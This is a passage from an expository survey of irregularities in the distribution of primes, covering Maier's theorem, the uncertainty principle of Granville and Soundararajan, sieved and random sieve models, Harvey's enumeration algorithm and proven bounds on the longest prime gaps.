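| 4.2 | 0.5615 | 1.0001 |

For a given λ, the factor at u = λ may be below 1 when we want a surplus of primes, or above 1 when we want a shortage. We can then take a larger u and cut the rows into pieces of length (log x)^λ. If a row has 1% too many primes, at least one of its pieces has a surplus of 1% or more, and the same goes for shortages. Maier's theorem therefore holds for each λ with the largest and smallest factors that occur at any u ≥ λ.

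When λ is just above 2, this guarantees intervals with nearly 11% too few primes and others with 1% too many. For λ = 3, the guaranteed surplus is about 0.5% and the shortage about 0.1%, and for λ = 4 the surplus is about one part in ten thousand. These are minimum values, and windows elsewhere in the cycle of remainders may be more extreme. Banks and colleagues explain that even the 11% shortage raises the predicted length of the longest gaps between primes.

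The swings shrink quickly as λ grows but never vanish, so no power of log x is long enough to make the prime number theorem hold in every interval. Granville thinks it plausible that the theorem does hold in intervals longer than every power of log x, though he would only safely conjecture this for lengths above x^ε, for any fixed ε > 0. The model's more precise claim, that the error is at most a constant times √y, fails for longer intervals too. Granville and Soundararajan showed that between any large X and 2X there are intervals where the error exceeds this bound, with lengths y greater than exp(c√(log x/log log x)) for some constant c, which is longer than any fixed power of log x.

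### Why the intervals are so hard to find

Maier's theorem does not contradict Selberg's because Maier's intervals are extremely rare. The rows of the matrix start at multiples of P. With R = P², the entries are near P³, so only about one number in x^(1/3) starts a row. Moving the start by a small fraction of the row's length changes the number of primes very little, so nearby starting points also give exceptional intervals. But all the rows together cover only a share y/P of the numbers in their range. This share tends to 0 very fast, and Selberg's theorem allows any set of exceptions whose share does so at any rate.

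The exceptions are still far more common than in Cramér's model, where their total number is almost surely finite. Granville notes that more than x/exp((log x)^c) of the starting points up to x give too many primes, and a similar number give too few, where c < 1 depends on λ. The divisor grows more slowly than any positive power of x, so there are more than x^0.99 exceptions once x is large enough.

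A table of primes was unlikely to reveal any of this. Near 10^18, the 0.5% surplus that Maier's theorem guarantees for λ = 3 amounts to only 9 primes, much less than the ordinary random variation, so no one could detect it by looking at individual intervals.

The 11% shortage appears only among enormous numbers, though it looks easier to detect. It depends on limiting formulas for the number of primes up to z² and for the product over small primes, and the ratio of these two quantities approaches its limit slowly. The table below compares the number of permitted columns in a row of length z² with the average for a window of that length.

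| z | Digits in P | Row length z² | Permitted columns | Average for that length | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | 18 | 2,209 | 315 | 306 | 1.028 |
| 100 | 37 | 10,000 | 1,205 | 1,203 | 1.002 |
| 1,000 | 416 | 1 million | 78,331 | 80,965 | 0.967 |
| 10,000 | 4,298 | 100 million | 5,760,227 | 6,088,000 | 0.946 |
| 100,000 | 43,293 | 10 billion | 455,042,920 | 487,529,000 | 0.933 |

The largest primorial below 10^18 is the product of the primes up to 47, and rows that begin at its multiples should have slightly too many primes instead of too few. A shortage of even 3% requires numbers with more than 400 digits. Computers can test numbers of that size for primality, so someone who knows where to look could observe the shortage by averaging over a few dozen rows, but nobody would find it by tabulating primes from the beginning. Granville and Lumley, who tabulated the fullest and emptiest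 intervals up to 10^12, warn that numbers in their range are still small enough for lesser terms in the formulas to have a significant effect.

### How early could someone have proved it?

Maier's proof used Gallagher's theorem of 1970, but Pintz found a simpler proof that uses older techniques instead. He takes z to be about (log x)^(1/N) for some N above 2, so that P is much smaller than any fixed power of x. The columns are then so long compared with their common difference that a formula for primes in arithmetic progressions, known since 1918, is accurate enough. Landau's result on exceptional zeros is from the same period.

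This proof gives weaker numerical bounds. A row of length (log x)^λ now has length z^(λN), so u equals λN instead of λ. Since λ and N are both above 2, u is above 4, where Maier's factor differs from 1 by at most about one part in ten thousand. But any fixed difference, however small, contradicts the model.

Pintz also located the irregular intervals more precisely. Maier's argument shows only that one lies between N and e^(c√N), where N is now any large number and c is a constant. Pintz found one between N and 3N for every large N. If an exceptional zero interfered, he removed a single prime from the primorial, which eliminated the zero and hardly changed the number of permitted columns. A proof of GRH would make this precaution unnecessary.

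The last result needed to prove Maier's theorem was Buchstab's theorem on numbers without small prime factors, which appeared in 1937, a year after Cramér's paper. According to Pintz, a number theorist could have proved Maier's theorem almost half a century before Maier did.

Pintz describes how a heuristic argument could have led to Maier's result. Cramér's model fails for even numbers and for pairs such as n and n+1, which suggests correcting it by deleting the multiples of small primes and raising the probabilities of the numbers that remain. In the corrected model, the number of primes in a short interval depends on how many of the remaining numbers it contains, and Buchstab had just shown that those numbers are unevenly spread.

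Proving that the real primes follow the survivors in any single short interval would be hopeless. But primes are P/φ(P) times as common among the survivors as among all numbers, and they are more common by the same factor in a permitted arithmetic progression with difference P. Number theorists had theorems about primes in such progressions. This suggests stacking many intervals on top of one another and counting the primes by column, a method that mathematicians have since extended to other sequences.

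Pintz's route is a reconstruction, and each step is easier to see once the result is known. Still, it shows that a lack of technique did not delay the discovery. Number theorists already had Hardy and Littlewood's correction for small primes, but they kept using the uncorrected model for intervals because it agreed with the tables and Selberg had proved it right almost everywhere.

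## Does the same fault affect other sequences and practical algorithms?

Maier's proof uses only the facts that primes avoid multiples of small primes and spread evenly over long arithmetic progressions. Mathematicians have since found the same irregularities in progressions with a large common difference, in patterns of primes and in many other sets of numbers.

### Primes in progressions with a large difference

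For each q, there are φ(q) progressions a, a + q, a + 2q, … in which a and q share no factor, and each should contain about π(x)/φ(q) of the primes up to x. GRH implies this for q up to nearly √x. When q is as large as x/(log x)^A, the progression has only about (log x)^A terms up to x, as many as one of Maier's intervals.

John Friedlander and Andrew Granville proved in 1989 that the primes do not always divide evenly among progressions this short. As Soundararajan states their result, for every A ≥ 1 there are large x and some q up to x/(log x)^A for which the number of primes up to x in one progression modulo q differs from π(x)/φ(q) by at least a fixed proportion.

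The proof changes the steps along the rows of Maier's matrix. Suppose q is a large prime and P is again the primorial of z. Row r now contains

rP + q, rP + 2q, …, rP + yq.

These numbers all leave the same remainder when divided by q, so the row consists of consecutive terms of one arithmetic progression. Since q shares no factor with P, the permitted columns are the same as in Maier's matrix, and the average number of primes per row differs from the prediction by the same factor, e^γ ω(u).

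Such values of q are common. Granville and Soundararajan, in *An uncertainty principle for arithmetic sequences* (2007), showed that for nearly every large q, some progressions modulo q contain too many primes and others too few. The possible exceptions are a thin set of q with very many small prime factors.

Friedlander and Granville's result limits how far the Elliott–Halberstam conjecture can extend. The conjecture concerns the sum, over all q up to some limit Q, of the largest error in the count of primes up to x among the φ(q) progressions for each q. The Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem shows that this sum is at most a constant times x/(log x)^A, for any fixed A, when Q = x^θ and θ is below 1/2. The conjecture, as stated in MathWorld's *Elliott-Halberstam Conjecture*, extends this bound to every θ below 1.

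A stronger version replaces x^θ by x/(log x)^B for some fixed B. Friedlander and Granville refuted it for every B. Each irregular q adds almost nothing to the total, but near this limit there are enough of them to exceed the bound.

Maier's method does not refute the version with θ below 1. When q is at most x^θ, each progression has at least about x^(1−θ) terms up to x, far more than any power of log x. At that length Maier's factor is too close to 1 to give a contradiction. The conditional bound of 6 on gaps between primes relies on a generalisation of this version, so the refutation does not affect it.

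### The uncertainty principle

In 2000, Antal Balog and Trevor Wooley found the same irregularities among the sums of two squares, such as 5 = 1 + 4 and 13 = 4 + 9. Until then, the irregularities had seemed peculiar to the primes. Granville and Soundararajan then proved a general theorem that covers both cases: if divisibility by small primes shapes a set of numbers strongly enough, the set cannot be evenly distributed both in short intervals and in arithmetic progressions.

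To state this precisely, let 𝒜 be the set and 𝒜(x) the number of its members up to x. Suppose that a share h(d)/d of the members is divisible by d, and that h(d₁d₂) = h(d₁)h(d₂) whenever d₁ and d₂ have no common factor. The function h then records how the set differs from the integers as a whole:

| Set | Share divisible by a prime p | h(p) |
|---|---|---|
| All integers | 1/p | 1 |
| Cramér's random set | 1/p | 1 |
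| Primes | 0 | 0 |
| Sums of two squares, for p = 5, 13, 17, … | 1/p | 1 |
| Sums of two squares, for p = 3, 7, 11, … | 1/p² | 1/p |

The last row covers primes that leave remainder 3 on division by 4. If such a prime divides a² + b², it must divide both a and b, so p² divides the sum. That is why 9 and 18 are sums of two squares but 3, 6, 12 and 15 are not. (The prime 2 needs separate treatment.)

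Suppose also that the number of members with remainder s on division by q depends only on the common factors of s and q. Then h determines the expected number up to x, which we can write as

𝒜(x) f_q(s) / (q γ_q).

For the primes, f_q(s) is 1 if s shares no factor with q and 0 otherwise, and γ_q is φ(q)/q.

Two quantities measure unevenness. Let Δ_q be the worst error in the count for any progression with difference q, as a multiple of 𝒜(x)/φ(q). Let Δ̃(y) be the worst relative error for any interval of length y between x/4 and x. For q up to √x and y up to x/4, Granville and Soundararajan show that

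(q/φ(q)) Δ_q + Δ̃(y) ≥ c × | (1/(γ_q y)) ∑ f_q(s) − 1 |,

where the sum runs over s from 1 to y and c is a positive constant.

The inequality comes from counting the members in a Maier matrix in two ways. Each row is an interval of length y that starts just after a multiple of q. Let ρ = 𝒜(x)/x be the average density. If the members were distributed perfectly evenly in intervals, every row would contain ρy of them. If they were distributed perfectly evenly in progressions, the average row would contain (ρ/γ_q) ∑ f_q(s). When these two numbers differ, at least one of the assumptions is wrong, and the right-hand side of the inequality measures how much they differ.

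That side depends only on q, y and h, so we can calculate it without knowing where the sequence's members are. For the primes, with q a primorial and y = z^u, it equals c × |e^γ ω(u) − 1|. Maier knew that the primes were evenly distributed among his progressions, so they had to be unevenly distributed among the intervals.

The disagreement can persist in longer rows only if h(p) is well below 1 for enough primes. Granville and Soundararajan assume that h always lies between 0 and 1 and that

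∑ (1 − h(p)) (log p)/p ≥ α log log x,

where the sum runs over primes up to log x. For the primes α is close to 1. For sums of two squares it is close to 1/2, because only half of all primes contribute. They then prove that, for any fixed α > 0 and any sufficiently large fixed u, at least one of the following holds once x is large:

- Some interval of length at least (log x)^u between x/4 and x has a count that is off by a fixed proportion.
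- Some progression has a count that is off by a fixed multiple of 𝒜(x)/φ(q), with q smaller than any fixed power of x.

Using a matrix whose rows and columns are both progressions gives a single conclusion rather than alternatives. Every set that meets the conditions is unevenly distributed in some progression with modulus q at most x/(log x)^u. This generalises Friedlander and Granville's result.

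The general theorem gives very weak numerical bounds. Even for the primes, it requires u to be at least 50,000 and x to have more than 10^1300 digits. At u = 50,000, it guarantees a relative error in the intervals of a constant times e^(−158,000,000), whereas Maier's argument gives 11% for some intervals. The theorem shows that the irregularity is widespread, but not that it would be noticeable in a particular set.

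The theorem does not apply to Cramér's random set because h(p) = 1 for every p. Granville and Soundararajan note that a randomly chosen set of integers almost surely has no irregularities of Maier's type. But choosing at random from a set that already avoids multiples of small primes does not remove them. If we flip a coin for each prime and keep those that come up heads, the remaining set still has h(p) = 0, so the theorem applies. It applies to every subset of the primes, so no choice of subset avoids the irregularities.

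Dense sets can have the fault too. The integers n with no prime factor between (log n)^0.99 and log n make up 99% of all integers, but this set and all its subsets are uneven in the same sense.

Smoothing out a set's distribution in intervals moves the irregularity to arithmetic progressions. Granville and Soundararajan start with the numbers up to a primorial q that share no factor with it, and divide the range into blocks of length about (log q)^4. If a block's count differs from the expected number by more than (log q)^3, they replace its members with an arbitrary selection of the expected size. Few blocks need this, so the new set is nearly identical to the old one, and it is evenly distributed in all intervals longer than (log q)^5. By the theorem, it must be unevenly distributed in some arithmetic progression.

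### Patterns of primes, and polynomials

The uncertainty principle concerns single numbers, but similar irregularities occur in patterns of primes. The Hardy–Littlewood conjecture remains open for patterns in one variable, such as n and n + 2. However, Ben Green and Terence Tao proved the corresponding formula for many patterns in two or more variables, such as the progression m, m + k, m + 2k, m + 3k. Each choice of m and k is a point in the plane, and the formula gives the number of points in a large square for which all four numbers are prime.

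Kaisa Matomäki, Xuancheng Shao, Tao and Joni Teräväinen showed that this formula still works in squares with sides slightly longer than X^(5/8), where X is the size of the coordinates. Pandey and Woo (2023) showed in *Small scale distribution of linear patterns of primes* that it fails in some much smaller squares. For every λ above 1, some squares with sides (log X)^λ contain more prime patterns than the formula predicts, by a fixed proportion, and others contain fewer. The number of ways to write a large odd number as a sum of three primes can likewise be too high or too low when two of the primes must lie in short intervals.

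The expected counts in these results already include the singular series, so multiplying Cramér's estimate by the right average correction for small primes does not make it accurate in every small region. Errors remain because a small region can contain an unusually high or low share of candidates with no small prime factor.

For a pattern of t numbers, Maier's factor appears once for each number, giving (e^γ ω(u))^t. Pandey and Woo point out that the counts for sufficiently long patterns can therefore be wrong by any constant factor. But those patterns would have to be extremely long, because the proof uses values of u above 100, where Maier's factor differs from 1 by less than one part in 10^200. The proof also does not cover twin primes, because Green and Tao's method requires at least two variables.

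Frank Thorne proved an analogue of Maier's theorem for polynomials over a finite field, where irreducible polynomials take the place of primes. André Weil had proved the analogue of the Riemann hypothesis in that setting in the 1940s, so the irregularities in Thorne's theorem are compatible with that analogue.

### An algorithm that needs a bound for every interval

Unlike most uses of the primes, the algorithm in *Faster enumeration of primes* (Harvey, 2026) depends on what happens in the rarest intervals. It lists all primes up to N in N(log log N)^(1+o(1)) bit operations, where o(1) tends to 0 as N grows. The previous record was about N log N, and writing out the list alone takes about N.

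Harvey first finds all numbers of the form m²p with p prime, which he calls square-primes. They include the primes and are about π²/6 ≈ 1.64 times as common. He finds them by multiplying polynomials whose exponents come from square numbers and checking which coefficients of the result are odd. Most coefficients are even, so calculating each one separately would waste time.

To save this work, Harvey divides the range into blocks of about ½ log³ N numbers and calculates only a short code for each. The codes, based on error-correction theory, contain enough information to recover the positions of up to about 4 log² N square-primes. If a block contains more than that, the decoder may return a wrong set of positions without any sign of error. The method therefore needs an upper limit on the number of square-primes that holds for every block.

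Harvey conjectures that the interval from x to x + log³ x always contains fewer than 3 log² x square-primes. The expected number is about 1.64 log² x. The algorithm would work with any other constant in place of 3 if the length of the codes were adjusted.

Such a bound would follow easily if Cramér's model were right about every interval of this length. The surpluses Maier found are too small to violate a bound of almost twice the average, but his theorem shows that the model is wrong about the rare intervals that matter here, so the model is no longer a reason to trust the bound. Selberg's result does not help either, because it allows exceptions and a single overfull block spoils the list.

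Harvey instead turns to Granville and Lumley's corrected model, which accounts for divisibility by small primes. It predicts that for intervals longer than log² x, the ratio for primes eventually stays below 1.79 but does not tend to 1. If the same bound applied to square-primes, the largest counts would be about 2.93 log² x, just under Harvey's limit. He suspects that a similar model works for square-primes but has not worked out the details.

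His main evidence is a computation covering every x up to 2^52, or about 4.5 × 10^15. Between 2^51 and 2^52, the number of square-primes in an interval of length log³ x differs from the expected number by up to 12.4% in either direction. Over the whole computation, the count never exceeds 2.1 log² x.

The extremes remain almost constant from 2^30 onwards. Harvey takes this as support for the corrected model, because in Cramér's model they would shrink towards zero. But they would shrink slowly, from a largest surplus of about 18% near 2^30 to about 16% near 2^52, according to a rough calculation for independent coin flips with the same density as the square-primes. The observed 12% is below both figures, so the data support the conjectured bound better than they support a particular explanation for it.

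The algorithm never outputs a wrong list, even if the conjecture is false. An overfull block always decodes to too few square-primes, so the total is too low. Harvey has the program compare this total with the exact number, which a separate method calculates in about √N operations, and report failure if they differ. A failure would disprove the conjecture.

Harvey also gives two slower versions that do not need the conjecture. Sieve methods cannot rule out overfull blocks, but they can show that such blocks are rare enough to find and test number by number. The randomized version takes N(log log N)^(2+o(1)) operations, and the deterministic one takes about N√(log N). None of the three algorithms is practical yet, mainly because they need too much memory.

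## How crowded or how empty can a short interval be?

Harvey's algorithm requires an upper bound on the number of primes in an interval. The opposite extreme is the longest gap between primes, which is the longest interval that contains none. Cramér's model predicts both by using coin flips that ignore divisibility to decide which numbers are prime. In the 1990s Granville corrected the model to account for divisibility by small primes, which changes both predictions.

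### The sieved model

Granville's sieved model accounts for divisibility by small primes exactly and selects from the remaining numbers at random. Between x and 2x, it deletes every number that has a prime factor up to z, where z is slightly smaller than log x. It then includes each remaining number n independently with probability (P/φ(P))/log n, where P is the product of the primes up to z. The higher probability makes up for the deletions, so the overall density is still 1/log n. Near 10^18, for example, deleting the multiples of the primes up to 31 leaves 15.3% of the numbers, and each of these belongs to the set with probability 15.8% instead of 2.4%.

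The bound z must be small enough for the cycle of remainders to repeat many times between x and 2x. The cycle has length P, which is roughly e^z. If z is log x divided by a slowly growing factor, P is eventually smaller than any fixed positive power of x.

Táfula (2025), in *A Note on the Cramér-Granville Model*, uses z = log n/log log log n and proves that the random set almost surely satisfies the Bateman–Horn conjecture, which extends the Hardy–Littlewood conjecture to polynomial patterns such as n and n² + n + 1. The number of ways to write a large even number as a sum of two members of the set also matches Hardy and Littlewood's prediction for primes. Cramér's model gets both the polynomial patterns and these sums wrong.

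### A larger constant for the longest gap

Suppose a window of y numbers contains S numbers that survive the deletions. The window has no members of the random set if all S coin flips fail, which happens with probability about

exp(−S × (P/φ(P)) / log x).

An average window has S = yφ(P)/P, so this probability is e^(−y/log x), the same as in Cramér's model. But windows of length y = c log² x that start just after a multiple of P have fewer survivors. Since z is close to log x, log y/log z is close to 2, where the Buchstab function is 0.5. As in Maier's matrix, these windows therefore have about e^γ/2, or 0.8905, times the average number of survivors. Such a window is empty with probability about x^(−0.8905c), while Cramér's model gives x^(−c).

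About x/P of these windows start between x and 2x. Because P is smaller than any fixed power of x, looking only at multiples of P barely changes the exponent, and the expected number of empty windows is about x^(1 − 0.8905c). This number grows with x as long as c is below 1/0.8905, which is 2e^(−γ) or about 1.123. Granville concluded that the longest gap in the sieved model is almost surely at least about 1.123 log² x, and he expected the same of the primes. At x = 10^18, this raises the value of the limiting formula from about 1,718 to 1,929.

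The constant is only a lower bound because other windows might have fewer survivors. We start windows at multiples of P because we can do the calculation there.

### The random sieve model

The sieved model leaves out the correlations that primes above z create between nearby numbers. Its singular series therefore stops at z, and its pattern counts have a relative error of roughly 1/log x. Near 10^8, where log x is about 18, we might delete the multiples of primes up to 17. The model then predicts about 6,200 too many twin primes up to 10^8, while the full Hardy–Littlewood formula is off by 56.

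Banks and colleagues designed their random sieve model to remove this error. For each prime p, the model selects one of the p possible remainders at random, independently of the other primes. A number n belongs to the set if, for every p up to about n^0.56, dividing n by p does not leave the selected remainder. The sieve of Eratosthenes finds the real primes in nearly the same way, but it always removes remainder 0 and stops at √n. The exponent 0.56 is e^(−γ), which by Mertens's theorem gives the set a density of 1/log n. Stopping the random sieve at √n would make the density too high by a factor of 1.123.

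This model chooses a random remainder for each prime p and removes the numbers that have it, rather than flipping a coin for each number. Each choice affects the whole number line, so whether n survives is correlated with whether n + 2 does. A pattern of k shifts that leave ν(p) different remainders on division by p survives the choice at p with probability 1 − ν(p)/p. Multiplying these probabilities over all the primes and comparing the product with 1/log^k n gives the full singular series.

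Banks and colleagues prove that the random set almost surely obeys the Hardy–Littlewood formula with an error of about √x, even for patterns of up to √(log x) numbers, provided the patterns don't span too wide a range. Number theorists expect an error of this size for the primes. The count of the random set's members up to x also has an error of about √x.

For the longest gap, the model leads to the interval sieve problem, which asks how few of the whole numbers from 0 to y can be left after removing one remainder class for each prime up to about √y (the exact limit is √(y/log y)). We call this minimum W(y). Removing the multiples of each prime leaves roughly the primes up to y, so W(y) is at most about y/log y.

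To see why W(y) determines the longest gap, consider windows whose length y is around log² x. The possible combinations of remainder classes for the primes up to √(y/log y) number fewer than any fixed power of x, so we can expect every combination to occur in many windows up to x. In the worst of these windows, W(y) numbers survive the small primes. The larger primes then act at random, and a given survivor escapes all of them with probability about e^γ log y/(2 log x). The chance that none escapes is roughly

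exp(−W(y) × e^γ log y / (2 log x)).

This equals 1/x when W(y) log y = 2e^(−γ) log² x. Banks and colleagues prove that the longest gap in their model is almost surely the largest y for which W(y) log y is below 2e^(−γ) log² x, up to a small change in the constant 2e^(−γ). They conjecture that the same formula holds for the primes.

If removing remainder 0 is nearly the best strategy, W(y) is close to y/log y and the longest gap is close to 1.123 log² x. Specialists generally believe that it is, but Banks and colleagues list finding even a heuristic reason for this as an open problem. The best proven lower bound on W(y), about 4y(log log y)/log² y, does not rule out gaps longer than log² x by a factor of order (log log x)/(log log log x), which tends to infinity.

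Gaps of order log² x also follow without any random model. Banks and colleagues show that such gaps occur in every set that satisfies a sufficiently uniform Hardy–Littlewood formula on average over patterns of up to about log x · log log x numbers.

### The scenario that GRH excludes

Exceptional zeros, also called Siegel zeros, would make W(y) much smaller. Such a zero for a modulus q would leave almost no primes, up to some large height, in half of the permitted remainder classes modulo q. We could label the terms a, a + q, a + 2q, … of one of these nearly empty classes as 0, 1, 2, …. Deleting the multiples of a small prime p from the progression removes one remainder class modulo p from the labels, so removing one class for each small prime would leave almost nothing in an interval of labels.

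Granville worked out how an infinite sequence of exceptional zeros would affect the interval sieve. As Jha explains, the predicted ratio of the longest gaps to log² x would then be infinite instead of 1.123.

GRH rules out these zeros, and mathematicians excluded them before any proof of GRH. In October 2026, *A quasi-Riemann hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions* (Thorner 2026) proved that a family of functions including all Dirichlet L-functions has no zeros with real part above 1 − 1/6000. When q is large, exceptional zeros would have to be closer to 1 than that. *An experimental AI-math challenge* (Tao 2026) links to a sketch of a proof that they do not exist, which Tao had posted a day earlier. These results remove one reason to expect an infinite constant, but do not prove that it is 1.123, or even finite.

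### Two conjectures that cannot both be true

In 1923 Hardy and Littlewood conjectured that no later interval of y numbers contains more primes than the numbers from 1 to y. This seems natural because primes thin out. The same paper contains their conjectured formula for patterns, and fifty years later Douglas Hensley and Ian Richards proved that the two conjectures contradict each other.

Let S(y) be the size of the largest admissible set that fits in an interval of y numbers. Granville and Lumley explain why no interval of y numbers beyond y can contain more than S(y) primes. No prime in such an interval is divisible by a prime up to y, so the primes there form an admissible set. If the Hardy–Littlewood conjecture on patterns is true, every admissible pattern is all prime infinitely often, so some intervals do contain S(y) primes. Under that conjecture, finding a y for which S(y) is greater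 than π(y) would therefore show that some later interval of y numbers contains more primes than the first y numbers do.

Hensley and Richards centred the interval on zero. The interval from −y/2 to y/2 contains 2π(y/2) numbers of the form ±p, with p prime. This is more than π(y), because there are more primes from 1 to y/2 than from y/2 to y. By the prime number theorem, the surplus is about (log 2) × y/log² y.

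This set is not yet admissible, because it contains small primes. We can delete p and −p for all primes p up to B = y/(M log y), with M fixed. This removes about 2y/(M log² y) numbers, which is less than the surplus if M is at least 3, so for large y the remaining set still has more than π(y) members.

To be admissible, the set must miss at least one remainder modulo every prime q. For q up to B, it misses remainder 0 because it contains no multiples of q. If q is larger than the number of members, the set is too small to cover all q remainders.

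The primes q between these two ranges need a different argument. For them, the proof that crowded intervals should exist relies on Westzynthius's theorem on long gaps between primes. For such a q, the interval contains at most about M log y numbers with any given remainder modulo q. For large y, Westzynthius's method gives a run of more than M log y consecutive numbers that each have a prime factor no larger than (log y)/2. The product of the primes up to (log y)/2 is about √y, which is less than q. By the Chinese remainder theorem, we can choose a remainder modulo q so that each number in our interval with that remainder is divisible by the same small primes as the corresponding number in the run. The set contains none of those numbers, so it misses this remainder.

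The surplus first appears at moderate lengths. Thomas Engelsma found an admissible set of 447 numbers in an interval of 3,159, while there are only 446 primes up to 3,159. An interval of that length with 447 primes should first occur among numbers with more than 170 digits, so its absence from the tables is no reason to prefer the conjecture about intervals. Number theorists generally trust the conjecture about patterns, which has passed much more demanding numerical tests.

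Cramér's model puts no limit on crowding in an interval of fixed length. The chance that y consecutive integers starting at n all belong to the random set is about 1/log^y n. The sum of these chances over disjoint blocks is infinite, so for every y the set almost surely contains infinitely many runs of y consecutive integers.

### How the largest count grows

Granville and Lumley estimated the maximum number of primes in an interval of length y that starts between x and 2x. For y below log x, they expect this maximum to be exactly S(y), the most primes that divisibility allows, which is about y/log y. Near 10^12, for example, an interval of 27 numbers contains one prime on average, but the fullest such intervals contain eight, which equals S(27).

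In longer intervals, the fullest admissible patterns are too rare to be all prime anywhere between x and 2x, so probability sets the limit. Let μ = y/log x be the average count. The Poisson distribution gives a count of k with probability about μ^k/k!, apart from a factor that hardly matters here. If y is much smaller than log² x, this probability falls to 1/x when k is about

log x / log((log² x)/y).

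According to this formula, the maximum grows by a factor of only log log x as y increases from log x to log² x, even though the interval becomes log x times as long. Granville and Lumley believe that nobody had noticed this before.

At y = t log² x, the average count is t log x, and a much higher count of u log x has probability about x^(−E), where

E = u log(u/t) − u + t.

The largest count corresponds to E = 1. In Cramér's model with t = 1, this gives u = e, so the fullest intervals should contain about 2.7 times the average number of primes. Granville and Lumley replace t by c₊t, where c₊ measures how far a window's count of integers with no small prime factors can exceed the average. They take c₊ = 1.015, which raises the maximum by about 1%. For the emptiest intervals, they replace t by c₋t and assume that c₋ = 0.8905. The minimum then stays at zero until y reaches 1.123 log² x, which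 agrees with Granville's constant. For longer intervals, such as those of length (log x)^3, they expect the extreme counts to remain fixed multiples of the average, as in Maier's theorem.

They compared these predictions with the primes near 10^9, 10^10, 10^11 and 10^12:

| Interval length y | Predicted maximum | Comparison with the data |
|---|---|---|
| Below log x | S(y) | Exact, and it stays exact up to about 1.5 log x |
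| Between log x and ½ log² x | log x / log((log² x)/y) | Fairly close, but the data curve bends the opposite way |
| Around log² x | u log x with c₊ = 1.015 | Prediction about 35% too high |

The minimum also disagrees with the prediction. In the data, every interval contains a prime once y reaches about 0.75 log² x, instead of the predicted 1.123 log² x. Granville and Lumley attribute the discrepancies mainly to the small size of the numbers, but they have no explanation for the bend in the middle range. The results are more encouraging for the ratio by which the maximum grows when y doubles. The predicted ratio has roughly the right shape, and it fits the data better as x increases.

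### Where the Poisson law stops

Gallagher's averaging argument supports Cramér's model for gaps of λ log x when λ is fixed. For gaps near log² x, where λ is about log x, the corrected models give different predictions from Cramér's. Jha investigated how large λ can become while the proportion of gaps longer than λ log x stays close to e^(−λ). In Cramér's random set, the proportion almost surely stays close to e^(−λ) as long as λ grows more slowly than log x.

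Jha's theorems assume a strong form of the Hardy–Littlewood conjecture, in which the formula holds with a small error for all patterns in a long window, including patterns whose size grows with x. Write L for log log x. Under this assumption, the law e^(−λ) holds for λ up to exp(0.37 √(L log L)). Once λ exceeds about exp(1.42 √(L log L)), long gaps are more common than the law predicts, by a factor that tends to infinity. The change therefore happens at the scale

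exp(Θ(√(log log x · log log log x))),

where Θ allows for a constant factor. This is larger than any fixed power of log log x but smaller than any fixed power of log x.

A rough calculation with Maier's windows gives the same scale. Suppose windows that start just after multiples of the primorial of z have a fraction δ fewer survivors than average. Each is then empty with probability e^(−(1−δ)λ), which is e^(δλ) times the usual probability. About one window in e^z starts just after such a multiple, so the empty windows among them outnumber the ordinary empty ones when δλ exceeds z.

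If the windows have length z^u, then log z is about L/u, because the logarithm of λ log x is close to L. A larger u makes the special starting points more common, but it also shrinks δ, which is about e^(−u log u) at best. The condition becomes

log λ > L/u + u log u.

The right-hand side is smallest when its two terms are about equal, at u ≈ √(2L/log L). Its value there is about √2 × √(L log L), which matches the constant in Jha's theorem.

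Vivian Kuperberg conjectured that the Poisson formula for the chance that an interval contains exactly k primes holds whenever λ grows more slowly than every power of log x and k is at most of order (log log x)². Under Jha's assumption, his result shows that this fails for the larger values of λ in that range, even for k = 0. But for smaller λ, he finds that the formula holds for much larger k than she proposed.

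### Proven bounds on the longest gap

Assuming the Riemann hypothesis, Cramér proved that the gap after a prime p is at most of order √p log p, which is still far above log² p.

Lower bounds on the largest prime gaps come from constructing long runs of composite numbers. The numbers from 24 to 28 are all divisible by 2, 3 or 5, and so are those from 54 to 58, because adding 30 does not change their remainders modulo 2, 3 and 5. More generally, suppose we can choose one remainder class modulo each prime up to w so that the classes cover all the numbers from 1 to y. The Chinese remainder theorem then gives a run of y consecutive composite numbers, each roughly e^w in size. To find long gaps up to X, we therefore take w close to log X and try to cover as long an interval as possible.

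Robert Rankin found an efficient covering in 1938, and for more than seventy years mathematicians improved only the constant in his bound. Ford, Green, Konyagin, Maynard and Tao then improved the bound by a growing factor. In August 2026, a manuscript by OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol improved it further. *A Tyro's Approach to the Tilted Sieve* (Freiberg, 2026) explains the manuscript's method in detail.

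Rankin's method uses some primes to cover most of the interval and then one further prime for each number left over. GPT-5.6 Sol's "tilted sieve" chooses the first remainder classes at random, but with a bias towards 0. With this bias, one can calculate how likely groups of composite numbers are to be left over together, and one further prime can then cover a whole group. Freiberg shows that the tilt improves on Rankin's bound even without the difficult methods of the intervening work.

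GPT-6 Astra soon produced a stronger bound on gaps. OpenAI announced two results on prime gaps when it launched the model. According to Freiberg, the proof fixes remainders for the primes up to w and shifts the run by a multiple of their product until every remaining number is composite. The extra divisors can be larger than w, so the proof gives longer gaps without a better covering.

In the next table, log₂ X means log log X, log₃ X means log log log X, and so on. Each bound holds up to a constant factor for large X.

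| Result | Lower bound on the longest gap up to X, divided by log X |
|---|---|
| Rankin | log₂ X · log₄ X / (log₃ X)² |
| Ford, Green, Konyagin, Maynard and Tao | log₂ X · log₄ X / log₃ X |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | log₂ X / log₄ X |
| GPT-6 Astra | (log₂ X)² · log₄ X / (log₃ X)² |

The models predict a constant times log X in the second column. Granville and Lumley report that Ford and his co-authors did not expect methods based only on small primes to get beyond about (log₂ X)². GPT-6 Astra's bound already reaches that size, apart from smaller factors, though its proof also uses larger primes. No proven bound is close enough to log² X to test a constant in front of it.

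### Can the data distinguish 1 from 1.123?

The evidence about the constant therefore comes from computation. *Conjectural Decidability of the Skolem Problem* (Luca, Ouaknine and Worrell, 2026) reports that the record ratio of a gap to log² p is still 0.9206, below both candidates.

The exact constant matters little for the problem that Luca and colleagues study, which is to find an algorithm that decides whether a sequence defined by a linear recurrence, like the Fibonacci numbers, ever contains a zero. They show that such an algorithm exists if a set containing almost all primes obeys a strengthened form of Cramér's conjecture, and the version of the conjecture they start from does not specify the constant.

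The longest gap up to 4 × 10^18 is 1,476. Here is how several formulas compare at that height:

| Formula | Longest gap up to 4 × 10^18 |
|---|---|
| 1.123 log² x | 2,060 |
| log² x | 1,835 |
| log x (log x − log log x) | 1,674 |
| log x (1.123 log x − 5 log log x + 6) | 1,512 |
| Actual value | 1,476 |

J. H. Cadwell suggested the third formula in 1971. Granville and Lumley preferred the fourth among the curves they fitted to the known gaps, so its agreement with the data is not independent evidence.

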